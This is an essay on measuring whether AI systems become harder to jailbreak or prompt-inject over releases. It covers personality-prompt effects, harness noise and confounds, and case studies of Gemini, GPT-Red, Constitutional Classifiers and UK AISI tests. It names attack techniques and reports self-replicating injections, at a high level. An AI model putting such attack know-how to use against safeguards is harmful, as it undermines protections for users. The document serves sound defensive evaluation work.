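Researchers prepared jailbreaks for seven small open models without a system prompt, then replayed the same jailbreaks after giving each model one of five personalities. Telling Llama 2 7B to be conscientious raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. A personality prompt lowered another attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the model easier to attack. Harmful requests sent without a jailbreak never succeeded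 under any personality, so testing with those alone would not have revealed this effect.

Everyday job descriptions had similar effects. Attacks on Llama 2 13B succeeded 14% of the time when the prompt didn't include a job description. Telling the model it was a philosophy tutor raised that rate by 50 points, while telling it that it was a performance engineer, who speeds up code, lowered it by 10. The effect of a personality depended on the model and the attack, so none was safe or dangerous in general.

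The prompt's wording also affected the success rate. When Park and colleagues had the "agreeable" prompt paraphrased ten times, the average success rate was 18.4%, compared with 6% for the original wording. A team that only tidies the language of its system prompt could see a change of that size.

To summarise how much the rate varies between prompts, Park and colleagues propose a State Sensitivity Indicator:

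$$\text{SSI}=1-2\times(\text{standard deviation of the ASR across prompts}).$$

An SSI of 1 means that the prompt makes no difference to how often attacks succeed. Without a prompt, attacks succeed at similar rates against Llama 3 8B (88%) and Llama 3.1 8B (90%), but the models' SSIs are 0.88 and 0.62. The SSI is easy to misread, though. Vicuna 7B has a nearly perfect score of 0.98 because attacks succeed at least 94% of the time under every prompt. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have similar SSIs, but personalities made Llama 2 7B easier to attack and Llama 3.1 8B harder. A list of success rates by prompt, with the highest one marked, would be more useful to a team than the SSI.

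These models were small and mostly old, and with 50 requests, each success changes the success rate by two percentage points. Nobody knows whether current commercial models are as sensitive. Even so, a team should treat an edit to its system prompt like a change of model. If the model and the prompt change together, testing all four combinations of old and new shows how much each contributed. A company that uses one model in several products needs a separate series for each prompt.

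### Noise from the test software

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B and varied only technical details. They say a competent researcher might choose each set-up in good faith.

| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended chat template, strict filter | 77% |
| Default template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
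| Meta's template, the attack tool's own filter | 78% |
| Meta's template, unusual characters allowed | 73% |
| Meta's template, model compressed to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The chat template is the fixed markup that separates the user's words from the model's. The filter removes attack strings containing special markers that a real user couldn't enter. Compressing a model means storing its numbers less precisely so it can run on cheaper hardware.

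Among the set-ups with a system message, the attack's success rate ranges from 71% to 85%. A team that switched from the Hugging Face template to Meta's between two tests could report an eight-point improvement in a model that hadn't changed. In another experiment, mishandling a single space character reduced the attack's success rate by 28%, and this error is easy to miss because the space doesn't show up in the printed text.

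Search budgets are easier to see but affect success rates just as much. On the model Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that wraps it in science fiction. The rewriting attack first ran five searches per request and succeeded on 64% of requests, while the fiction attack got one response per request and succeeded on 32%. They then cut the rewriting attack to one search and gave the fiction attack five responses. The rates became 16% and 66%, so the rewriting attack went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind.

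Both attacks could now produce at most five candidate answers, but the comparison wasn't equal, because the rewriting attack had fewer starting points and uses extra calls to the model for rewriting and checking. Beyer and colleagues suggest fixing either the attacker's budget or the success rate and comparing the other. For a team's own series, the simplest rule is to keep the same number of searches, number of attempts and stopping rule.

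A team can detect changes in its test software with little effort by running the same few hundred recorded attacks on a reference model before every test. The model has downloadable weights and the team never updates it, so the attacks' success rate should change only by chance. If the rate jumps after an upgrade of the test software, the upgrade is probably the cause, and the team can investigate it before drawing conclusions about its own system. The check covers only the parts of the software used for both models, so it would miss a fault in the template for the team's own model.

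### Keeping the old attacker or starting again

When a team replaces an automated attacker built on an open model, the old one is easy to keep, and it makes sense to run both for at least one version. The old attacker's results show whether the system has become harder for the same opponent to break, and the new attacker's results show how well it resists the best attacker the team now has. If only the old attacker's success rate is falling, the system is improving but perhaps not as fast as attackers are.

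A small overlap is enough when the effect is large, as the 500-request test for Fable 5 shows, but the team needs the full suite when the effect is small. The team can't hold people constant in the same way, but a few of the earlier red-teamers can attack both the old and the new version alongside the newcomers.

Once the old attacker succeeds so rarely that further security improvements would not be visible in its success rate, the team can drop it from the trend, as it would a worn-out attack, and still run it once or twice a year.

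Some changes call for a new series from the start:

- The team has changed its attack goals or its definition of success so much that the old figures describe something else.
- The product has become a different kind of system, for instance because a chatbot can now send emails and issue refunds.
- The old version is gone and the two suites have no attacks in common, so the team can neither do a bridge run nor form a matched subset.
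- A bridge run gives very different ratios for different families of attack, so that no single link fits them all.

In these cases, the chart should show a gap between the two series. If the team can plan the change, it should end the old series with a full test, run several times, because it may never be able to repeat that test.

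## Finding out whether the intervention caused the fall

Even if a team keeps its scorer, attacks and settings the same and measures a fall in ASR too large for chance to explain, it may still not know what caused the fall. The team can't directly observe the ASR that the same system would have had under the same attacks without the intervention, so it has to estimate that rate to credit the intervention.

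A team can test fairly easily whether a filter caused the fall, by switching it off and attacking again. The effect of retraining is harder to test. Comparing the new model with the old one doesn't isolate the effect of the security training, because developers usually change plenty of other things between two models. The proper comparison would be with a second copy of the new model, trained in the same way but without the security data, which is expensive to produce.

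### Other explanations, and how to check them

Something else in the release may have lowered the attack success rate (ASR), such as a new system prompt or the removal of a tool. Testers can check this by removing the intervention, leaving everything else unchanged, and testing again. Attacking the versions with and without the intervention in the same week and in random order helps ensure that any change at the supplier's end affects both.

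The ASR may also fall because the system refuses more of everything. A filter that blocked 44% of all messages at random would cut a one-attempt ASR from 30% to about 17% without detecting any attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's filter refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Besides measuring over-refusal on both versions, a team can adjust them until they refuse ordinary messages equally often, then compare their ASRs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this by setting rival filters to refuse 0.1% of the messages in a public collection of chatbot conversations. A model that often gives no answer, as Fable 5 did in AI4I's tests, will also look resistant, so missing replies need the same attention.

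A third possibility is that the system can't do what the attacker wants. In the Google DeepMind report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn against mistaking a lack of ability for security. In their tests, attackers had more trouble making Gemini 2.0 leak a password reset token than a passport number, probably because the tokens averaged 65 characters and the passport numbers had at most ten.

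To check whether the attack success rate (ASR) fell because the model got worse at the action the attacker wants, the team can ask for the same action openly, as the user. In a hypothetical example, the old version sends a certain kind of email correctly 90% of the time when the user asks for it, and the new version does so 60% of the time. The ASR for attacks that need such an email falls from 18% to 12%. Dividing each ASR by the matching success rate gives 20% both times, so the new version is probably just worse at sending email and no better at resisting the attack.

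The developers may also have trained the system on the test. Training on a fixed suite of attacks makes the suite a less useful measure of security, and the same can happen with a fixed attacker if its attacks go into the training data. Evaluators can test for this by using attacks from a source that contributed nothing to training. If the attack success rate falls by 40 points on the kind of attack in the training data and by 5 on other kinds, most of the gain is specific to what the developers trained on.

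### Testing two changes separately

In this invented example, a company retrains its model and adds an input filter in the same release. Its red team attacks the old and retrained models, each with and without the filter, making one attempt at each of 400 goals.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 30% | 18% |
| With the filter | 12% | 9% |

A team that measured the attack success rate only on the old system (30%) and the finished release (9%) would find a fall of 21 points. If it thought of the release as the one that added the filter, it would report that the filter had cut successful attacks by 70%. But the model was also retrained for that release, and these two measurements give equal reason to credit the retraining with the whole fall.

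The other two cells show that both claims are wrong. The filter lowers the ASR by 18 points on the old model but only 9 on the new one. Retraining lowers it by 12 points without the filter but only 3 with it. Each change's effect depends on whether the other is in place, so the right figure to use depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to keep paying for the filter on its new model needs the 9-point figure, while a customer still running the old model needs the 18-point one.

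The separate gains don't add up to the total because the two changes stop some of the same attacks. If they did, 18 points from the filter and 12 from retraining would have brought the ASR to zero. It is more reasonable to expect the filter to let through the same share of otherwise successful attacks on both models. That share is 40% on the old model (12 of 30), so the expected ASR with both changes is 40% of 18%, or 7.2%. The measured 9% is a little worse, but chance could explain the difference.

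Averaging each change's two effects divides the credit into 13.5 points for the filter and 7.5 for retraining, which add up to 21. This is a fair way to split the total, but the averages don't describe what would happen to an actual system if the company removed one of the changes.

With 400 goals per cell, and treating the four samples as independent, the filter's 9-point effect on the new model has a margin of error of about 5 points. The 3-point effect of retraining with the filter in place has a margin of about 4 points, so the team can't tell whether retraining adds any protection beyond the filter's. Comparing the cells goal by goal would narrow both margins.

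Five changes can be combined in 32 ways, which is more than most teams can test. A team can instead start from the finished release and remove one change at a time, which takes fewer tests. The results show what each change adds to the others. But if two defences stop exactly the same attacks, removing either one alone makes no difference, and the team might wrongly conclude that it needs neither.

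### Gemini: fixed and adaptive attacks

Shi and colleagues studied whether an injection in an email or a calendar event could make Gemini send a user's private data to an attacker. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on a large set of successful injections, paired with replies that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. The researchers compared it with a version of Gemini 2.0 that had no defences against injection.

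The fixed test had 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools that Google had kept out of the security training. The attack success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5.

Shi and colleagues then ran three automated attacks on each model to search for new injections. TAP (tree of attacks with pruning) develops many wordings and discards the weak ones. In the actor-critic attack, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements. Beam search adds random text and keeps whatever raises the chance of success. The table gives the ASR of each attack's best injection for stealing a passport number.

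| Adaptive attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which is the average fall in percentage points over these six pairs. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, and with TAP the ASR in the calendar scenario fell by only 5.4 points. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have thought Gemini 2.5 more robust than it is.

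Google included the email tool in the security training but not the calendar tool, so the table also gives a rough check on whether the training generalised. Under TAP, the ASR fell by 46 points for email and 5 for the calendar, as one would expect if the training had mostly taught the model about email. Under the other two attacks, the ASR fell more for the calendar, but it had also started higher there, so the results don't settle the question.

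These figures don't isolate the effect of the security training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a much more capable model. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and they suspect that this limited the improvement against TAP and the actor-critic attack. If they are right, the training helped more than the figures in the table show.

The report also contains the numbers for a real two-by-two test, using TAP in the calendar scenario. The second intervention was a warning, placed after the retrieved text, not to reveal the user's private information.

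| | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 100% | 94.6% |
| With the warning | 10.8% | 6.2% |

The warning lowers the ASR by 88 or 89 points on either model, while switching to the adversarially trained model lowers it by about 5. Those 5 points are doubtful, because each cell depends on how well one search went. Someone who saw only the 100% and the 6.2% might well credit the adversarial training instead of the warning, since the training took far more work.

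Shi and colleagues say the warning could be hard to use in a product, because people sometimes want an assistant to pass on their private details, for instance to someone they trust. There is less evidence on whether the training had drawbacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard, which put it level with other leading models at its launch. That suggests the training did no great harm to general quality, but the score doesn't measure how often the model now ignores legitimate instructions in an email.

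Adaptive attacks weren't always stronger than fixed ones. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks against eight defences for Gemini 2.0, and the adaptive attack did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 cases. In the other eight, the fixed attack, developed on the undefended model, worked better, perhaps because the defended model gave the adaptive search too little feedback. A team should therefore run both adaptive and fixed attacks on each model version and report the higher success rate.

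### GPT-Red: an attacker that supplies the training data

GPT-Red is an OpenAI model that writes prompt injections, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). It earned rewards for hijacking a varied group of other models, which earned rewards for resisting the attacks and finishing their tasks. In a typical scenario, GPT-Red can change one tool response or a few unimportant files, and try out its attack on the target before submitting it.

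GPT-Red is a strong attacker. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a copy of Gray Swan's competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

The results for GPT-5.6 vary enormously with the test:

| Test | Earlier models | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | GPT-5.1: 94.8% succeed | 4.1% |
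| GPT-Red's direct injections | Higher | 0.05% |
| New indirect injections, which GPT-Red adapts to each model | Falls with each release from GPT-5.3 | Under 4% |
| Indirect injections on held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Not compared | 11% to almost 50% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition, replayed | GPT-5.1: 13% of scenarios | 0% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the rate for "stronger" injections at about 3.8%. That figure isn't comparable with GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1, which is the share of scenarios where GPT-Red found a working attack, not an average over attempts.

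The steady fall from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 comes from fresh attacks on each model, which makes it better evidence than a replay. But the test favours GPT-5.6, because that model had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and because GPT-Red had practised on earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5, but not on GPT-5.6. Both would make the last step of the trend look steeper than it would for an unrelated attacker. The fall does show that training on GPT-Red's attacks worked against GPT-Red.

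To guard against this problem, OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding out of training. The failure rates between 11% and almost 50% come from these tests. (Wallace and colleagues say that grading errors and ambiguous tasks keep any model from a perfect score on some tests, so the true rates may be lower.) The model's resistance carried over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, though far from completely. The tests didn't measure how well it carries over to an attacker with a different style.

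The human-written attacks are more relevant to that question. After correcting one grading error, OpenAI found that none of them worked on GPT-5.6. But people had written them for earlier models, and the attacks could not adapt to GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also did better than GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust, a set of attacks from an online game. In an outside test, Trajectory Labs' attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, even though they were tuned on a Claude model. The published comparison did not test those attacks on any earlier GPT model, so the figure doesn't show whether GPT models had become harder to attack.

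Even if the models really did become harder for all attackers to attack, something other than GPT-Red might have caused the improvement. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already contributed to training, from GPT-5.2 onwards according to Wallace and colleagues, or from GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI. Every release in the trend therefore combined some GPT-Red training with whatever else OpenAI changed. GPT-5.1 was trained without GPT-Red, but OpenAI made five releases' worth of other changes between it and GPT-5.6.

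The best causal evidence in the paper comes from a smaller experiment on direct injections. Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a model with fixed instructions, a model that could also test its attacks on the target, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the fastest improvement on held-out tests and the most robust final model. Since the experiment varied the attacker, the attacker probably caused the difference. The effect may not be as large in a full-sized model that uses tools.

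OpenAI says it tested for over-refusal and loss of ability and found normal capabilities unaffected. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't check whether GPT-5.6 refuses slightly more than its predecessors.

The low rates also apply only to the goals tested. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September that GPT-Red had found injections that spread like a computer worm, with agents copying them into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw this only in simulations. The example goals in the July paper include stealing data, running untrusted code and deleting files, but not self-replication.

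### Constitutional Classifiers: automated tests and public attacks

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block harmful content, such as help with chemical weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that another model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. Because the classifiers are separate from the chatbot, testers can compare the same chatbot with and without them.

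Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without their classifiers, using kinds of jailbreaks that they had left out of the classifiers' training. The ASR was 86% without the classifiers and less than 5% with them. Because the model and the attacks were the same, the classifiers almost certainly caused the fall. The size of the fall is less certain, because the attacks were fixed and because Sharma and colleagues had used their collection of jailbreaks to choose the classifiers' thresholds, which may have exaggerated the fall slightly.

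The intervention increased computing by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, measured on 5,000 real conversations. The rise in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Most conversations have nothing to do with chemistry, so the overall figure is a poor guide to how much refusals rose for chemists.

The same paper describes a public bug bounty that offered up to $15,000 for a single method of getting answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. None of their 113 reports got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, although nine got more than six.

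However, the programme and the automated test used different systems. The programme tested the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Its classifiers were larger than those in the automated test and covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. The paper therefore has evidence that one system withstood skilled people and that another was practical to use, but not that any single system met both requirements.

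The programme also had no comparison group, because nobody attacked an unguarded model on the same terms. To estimate what the classifiers contributed, Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts. About 14% succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

The starting rate is much lower than 86% because participants had reworded their questions to get past the classifiers, often until little harm was left in them. The classifiers cut the rate by at least 81 percentage points in the automated test and only 13.5 here, but the proportional cuts are similar, at least 94% and about 96%. The split between the two classifiers is less informative. The input classifier is credited with 12 of the 13.5 points partly because it came first. If Sharma and colleagues had begun with the output classifier,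 every attack that both can stop would have been credited to that one instead.

#### Four later systems

Cunningham and colleagues report on bounty campaigns against four systems. The first was Anthropic's newer version of the original two-classifier design. The second used an "exchange" classifier, which judges each answer together with the question that led to it. The third had two stages, with a classifier that needs little compute deciding which conversations a better one should examine. The fourth replaced the low-compute classifier with a check on the chatbot's internal activity. A serious find is an attack that gets the system to answer at least six of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

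| System | Serious finds | Queries | Finds per 1,000 queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the original design got the chatbot to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Red-teamers in the 2025 programme had found no such attack in thousands of hours. The questions, the chatbot and the classifiers had all changed between the two tests, but a likely reason for the difference is that the design was now running at a refusal rate that users would tolerate.

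The rate of serious finds fell by almost three quarters from the original design to the final system. But at the original rate, 198,000 queries would have produced only 3.7 finds on average, and would have produced one or none about 12% of the time by chance. That calculation assumes queries are independent, which favors the conclusion that the intervention worked.

The model behind the classifiers also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first campaign to Opus 4 in the next two and Sonnet 4.5 in the last. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because most of the protection comes from the classifiers. The changes to the programme seem to matter more. For the two-stage and final systems, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and stopped charging queries against participants' credits. Free queries encourage people to send more of them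 for each idea, which lowers the number of finds per thousand queries even if security stays the same. Anthropic also gave participants practice questions with marking guides, which should have raised the rate, and the net effect of these changes is unknown.

Measuring hours instead of queries can change how two systems compare. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system had almost the same rate of serious finds per query, but red-teamers took less time on average to make each serious find against the two-stage system.

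No bounty participant got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and considerable effort. When a bounty programme turns up no universal jailbreak, the result can therefore depend on who took part and how strong their incentive was.

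The evidence on refusals is better than the evidence on attacks because it comes from real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that the refusal rate fell from 0.073% with their own version of the original design to 0.050% with the final system. They also compare the final rate with the 0.38% in the first paper, which makes the improvement look more than sevenfold. The exchange and two-stage systems both refused less than the final one. The clearest gain is in computing, since the final system uses 3.5% as much as the original design.

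### Bounties and incidents after release

After release, a company also learns about weaknesses from ongoing bounty programmes and from attacks on real users, neither of which depends on the company's idea of what to test. But the number of bounty reports, like any count of weaknesses, depends on how hard people looked.

Payment affects how serious the reports are as well as how many arrive. In the 2025 programme, participants earned their reward once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to seek more detail. In the later campaigns, Anthropic paid 5% extra for each answer with at least three quarters of the detail. More detailed answers under the new rules wouldn't show that the classifiers had become weaker.

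A company should also trace each report to its cause before counting it for or against an intervention. One report in the 2025 programme looked like a completely successful attack until Anthropic found that a software fault had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (pieces of text) after the classifier flagged an answer. If that fault had caused ten reports, fixing it would have removed all ten without improving the classifier.

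Counts of incidents depend on traffic. Suppose a company confirms 12 successful attacks in a quarter with 2 million conversations and 9 in a quarter with 500,000. The count has fallen by 25%, but the rate has tripled, from 6 to 18 per million. The rate per conversation can also mislead, because it depends on how many of those conversations are attempted attacks. A criminal group that moves to another product will lower the rate, and a news story about a jailbreak can raise it by bringing in people who want to try it.

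The company also counts only the attacks it notices. If better monitoring raises the share it detects from 30% to 60%, the count doubles with no change in security. The company can estimate that share by sending known attacks through the live system from test accounts and checking how many are detected, although real attackers may be harder to spot.

Randomisation deals with most of these problems. The company switches the new filter on for a randomly chosen half of its accounts and compares confirmed attacks in the two halves over the same weeks, with the same publicity and monitoring. Successful attacks are rare, so the test needs many conversations. If the rate is 6 per million conversations and the filter halves it, the company needs about 8 million conversations in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Attackers may also open new accounts until they get one without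 the filter, which would make the filter look more effective than it is.

When the potential harms are serious, a company can't responsibly leave half of its users unprotected for an experiment. If it can't switch the filter on everywhere at once, it can at least choose at random which customers get it first. It can also run a filter in "shadow" mode before release, where it marks messages but doesn't block them. Anthropic ran its final system this way for a month to measure the 0.05%. Shadow mode can also show which known attacks in real traffic the filter would have stopped, but not what the attackers would have tried next.

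## Reporting a trend and checking one that others report

Managers, customers and regulators rarely see a red team's records, so they have to decide from a percentage or a chart whether a system has become harder to attack. The details they need to make that decision fit on one page.

### A one-page form

The entries in this form are invented. They continue the customer-service assistant example, and the paired result is the 400-goal comparison from the section on chance.

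| Line | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On these 400 goals, a single attempt succeeds less often on version 3.2 than on 3.1. No claim about attackers who adapt. |
| Versions and settings | 3.1 (assistant-2026-05-14) and 3.2 (assistant-2026-06-08). Both with system prompt v12, order-lookup tool v3, no input filter, low reasoning, temperature 0.7. |
| Attack suite | 400 held-out goals, 100 in each of four categories. No changes since the last report. |
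| Attacker and budget | Fixed prompts, one attempt per goal, 10–12 June, versions in random order. |
| Scorer and its errors | Model scorer v6 for both. People checked every counted success and overturned 3 on version 3.1 and 2 on 3.2. They found no missed successes among 100 counted failures from each version. |
| Paired result | 48 of 400 (12%) against 32 of 400 (8%). Fall of 4 points, 95% interval 0.8 to 7.2. |
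| New weaknesses | 14 goals reached only on 3.2. In replays, 11 of these attacks also work at times on 3.1. Three weaknesses are new, one of them high severity (W-031: pays a refund without an order number). |
| Legitimate requests refused | 15 of 500 (3%) against 25 of 500 (5%). Rise of 2 points, interval −0.4 to 4.4. |
| Breaks in the series | Scorer v6 replaced v5 on 9 June. Version 3.1 has results from both. |

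The team should write the claim before it runs the test, including what it doesn't claim.

The scorer line shows no missed successes among 100 counted failures, but by the rule of three, up to 3% of all the failures could still be missed successes. That would add almost 3 points to the success rate on either version. If the scorer missed that many on version 3.2 and none on 3.1, the real fall would be just over 1 point instead of 4. The interval for the paired result doesn't account for this possible error.

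An outsider can check a developer's reported trend by filling in the same form from what the developer has published. A blank line usually means that the published figures can't support some part of the claim, though the trend may still be correct.

### Drawing the chart

Suppose the team also has results from the old scorer for versions 2.9 and 3.0. The chart shows the versions from left to right in order of testing, with the one-attempt success rate on a vertical axis that starts at zero. A grey line for scorer v5 falls from 17% on version 2.9 to 14% on 3.0 and ends at 10% on 3.1. A black line for scorer v6 starts at 12% on version 3.1 and falls to 8% on 3.2. Version 3.1 therefore has two points, and a dashed vertical line through them is labelled "scorer changed, 9 June". A smaller panel under the chart shows the share of legitimate requests that each version refused.

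If the team had instead plotted the figures it published at the time as a single line, the last step would be a drop from 10% to 8%. That is half the drop found by using scorer v6 for both versions.

Error bars on the separate points can also mislead. The bar for version 3.1 runs from about 9% to 15% and the bar for 3.2 from about 5% to 11%. Because they overlap, many readers would conclude that nothing had changed. The goal-by-goal comparison is more precise than the bars suggest, so the team should print the result of that comparison between the two points.

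### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares how long an expert took to break the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. In both tests, the expert was looking for a universal jailbreak, here meaning an attack that makes the system comply with a high share of forbidden requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the earlier system and over 7 hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

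The two tests covered the same area of misuse, and the attacks they produced worked about equally well. But on the earlier system, a publicly known attack was enough, so the 10 minutes don't include the time somebody else spent discovering it. On the later system, the expert had to develop a new attack. The institute also doesn't name the systems, so readers can't tell whether one developer improved or two developers differ.

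The attackers had probably changed as well. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's red teaming, Davies (2025) says that whenever defenders make progress, his team also comes up with more sophisticated attacks. Better attacks would shorten the later time, so the real improvement may be larger than it looks.

The factor of 40 is very uncertain because it rests on a single time for each system. If an expert's chance of success were the same in every hour, the 95% interval for the ratio between the average times would run from about 1 to about 1,600. That assumption is crude, especially for an attack the expert already knew, but with only two observations, the ratio would be imprecise even under a better model.

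Davies calls the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric" and gives figures that show how much the choice of test matters. One model took about 5 hours to break with requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes with other harmful requests, a thirtyfold difference that does not reflect any change over time. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours.

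The UK AI Security Institute attributes the trend to added layers of safeguards, such as classifiers, and to companies' work to find and fix universal jailbreaks. It also has some evidence that the trend isn't simply due to models becoming more capable. In data from a public competition, differences in general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

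The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented the finding without several of its limits. According to the release, the time rose from minutes to several hours "between model generations", a "roughly 40-fold improvement". The passage doesn't mention biology, and "generations" suggests successive versions of one product.

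The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute later needed 6 hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That jailbreak was for cyberattack requests, so the figure doesn't extend the series, and placing it after the 7 hours would wrongly suggest that progress had stalled. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

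The figures do support the narrower conclusion that a public attack was enough to break one leading system, while another, released six months later, took an expert most of a working day to break. The institute has also found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

Testers would have to attack each new release in the same way to measure a rate of improvement. FAR.AI's cost estimates could become a series of such measurements, but so far they mainly compare developers at one date.

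### JailMeter: one scorer for twelve models

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied one scorer to 11 published attack methods and 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who sampled 392 responses per request.) The scorer removes everything in a response that is irrelevant to the original request, then judges whether the rest fits the request and answers it completely.

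They also tested existing scorers on 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of which contained a stock refusal. People had judged 73 of these responses to be successful attacks. The study's figures imply that one published scorer counted 305 as successes and another counted none.

With the single scorer, attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, and the trend was clearest within each family. Part of the form is easy to fill in, since the requests, the attack methods and the scorer were the same for every model. Other lines are weaker:

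- **Scorer errors.** A compact version of JailMeter did the rescoring. On the 330 labelled responses, it caught 66 of the 73 successes and wrongly counted 9 of the 257 failures. But all of those responses came from GPT-4o mini, so the study doesn't establish how often the scorer errs on the other 11 models.
- **Attacker.** Huang and colleagues appear to have used the same 660 prepared attacks (60 requests with each of 11 methods) on every model. All the methods were already public, so developers of the newer models could have trained against them.
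- **Precision.** Each combination of model and method covers only 60 requests. A success rate of 20% then has a margin of error of about 10 points.

Huang and colleagues also warn that small models can have lower attack success rates than large ones because they often fail to follow a complicated jailbreak and produce something incoherent or off the subject. In an invented example, a small model refuses 20 of 60 disguised requests, garbles 34 and answers 6. A large model refuses 42, garbles 3 and answers 15. The attack success rate is 10% for the small model and 25% for the large one, although the small model refuses less than half as often. If the small model's next version understands the disguises better, its rate may rise sharply without any change in its safety training.

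A team can look for this effect by disguising harmless requests in the same way. If a model can't answer those either, its failure to answer harmful ones is little evidence that it is secure. It also helps to report refusals and failed answers separately, and to compare models of similar size.

Some attack methods also did much worse than their inventors had reported. These methods reword or split up the request until it no longer means quite the same thing, so the model willingly answers a different question. Comparing an inventor's figure for an old model with JailMeter's figure for a new one could therefore make the new model look safer just because JailMeter's scoring is stricter.

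The study supports the claim that known attack methods work less often on newer Llama and GPT models. It doesn't show how well those models would resist an attacker who adapts their methods. The Gemma results also show that a newer generation can be easier to attack.

### One developer's system cards

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards contain some of the most detailed public figures on prompt injection. They cover several releases between late 2025 and July 2026, but the tests changed from card to card.

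| Setting | Opus 4.5 card | Opus 4.6 card | Opus 4.8 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, up to 100 attempts | Indirect injections, plus a combined score that includes direct attacks | Indirect only, with corrected grading | Indirect only |
| Coding, up to 200 attempts | Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade; no safeguards | Shade, with and without safeguards | Newly trained Shade attacker, with and without safeguards |
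| Computer use, up to 200 attempts | Shade | Stronger Shade attacker, plus results from the old one | Shade attacker from the Opus 4.7 card |
| Browser | 100 attempts per environment; a model scores | 10 attempts; a program scores | 10 attempts; a program scores; new environments and attacks |

For Opus 5, Anthropic reported a different Gray Swan benchmark with up to 15 attempts. It appears to have kept the browser test, because the test's figures for Opus 4.8 are the same in both cards.

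For computer use with extended thinking, 200 attempts and no safeguards, the results on each model's own card are 0% for Opus 4.5, 78.6% for Opus 4.6 and 50.0% for Opus 4.8. The rise from 0% to 78.6% reflects a change of attacker. The old attacker had stopped finding anything against Opus 4.5 in that mode, so Anthropic had Gray Swan supply a stronger one, against which Opus 4.5 also reached 78.6%. A trend copied from the cards would therefore make it look as if security had collapsed and then partly recovered.

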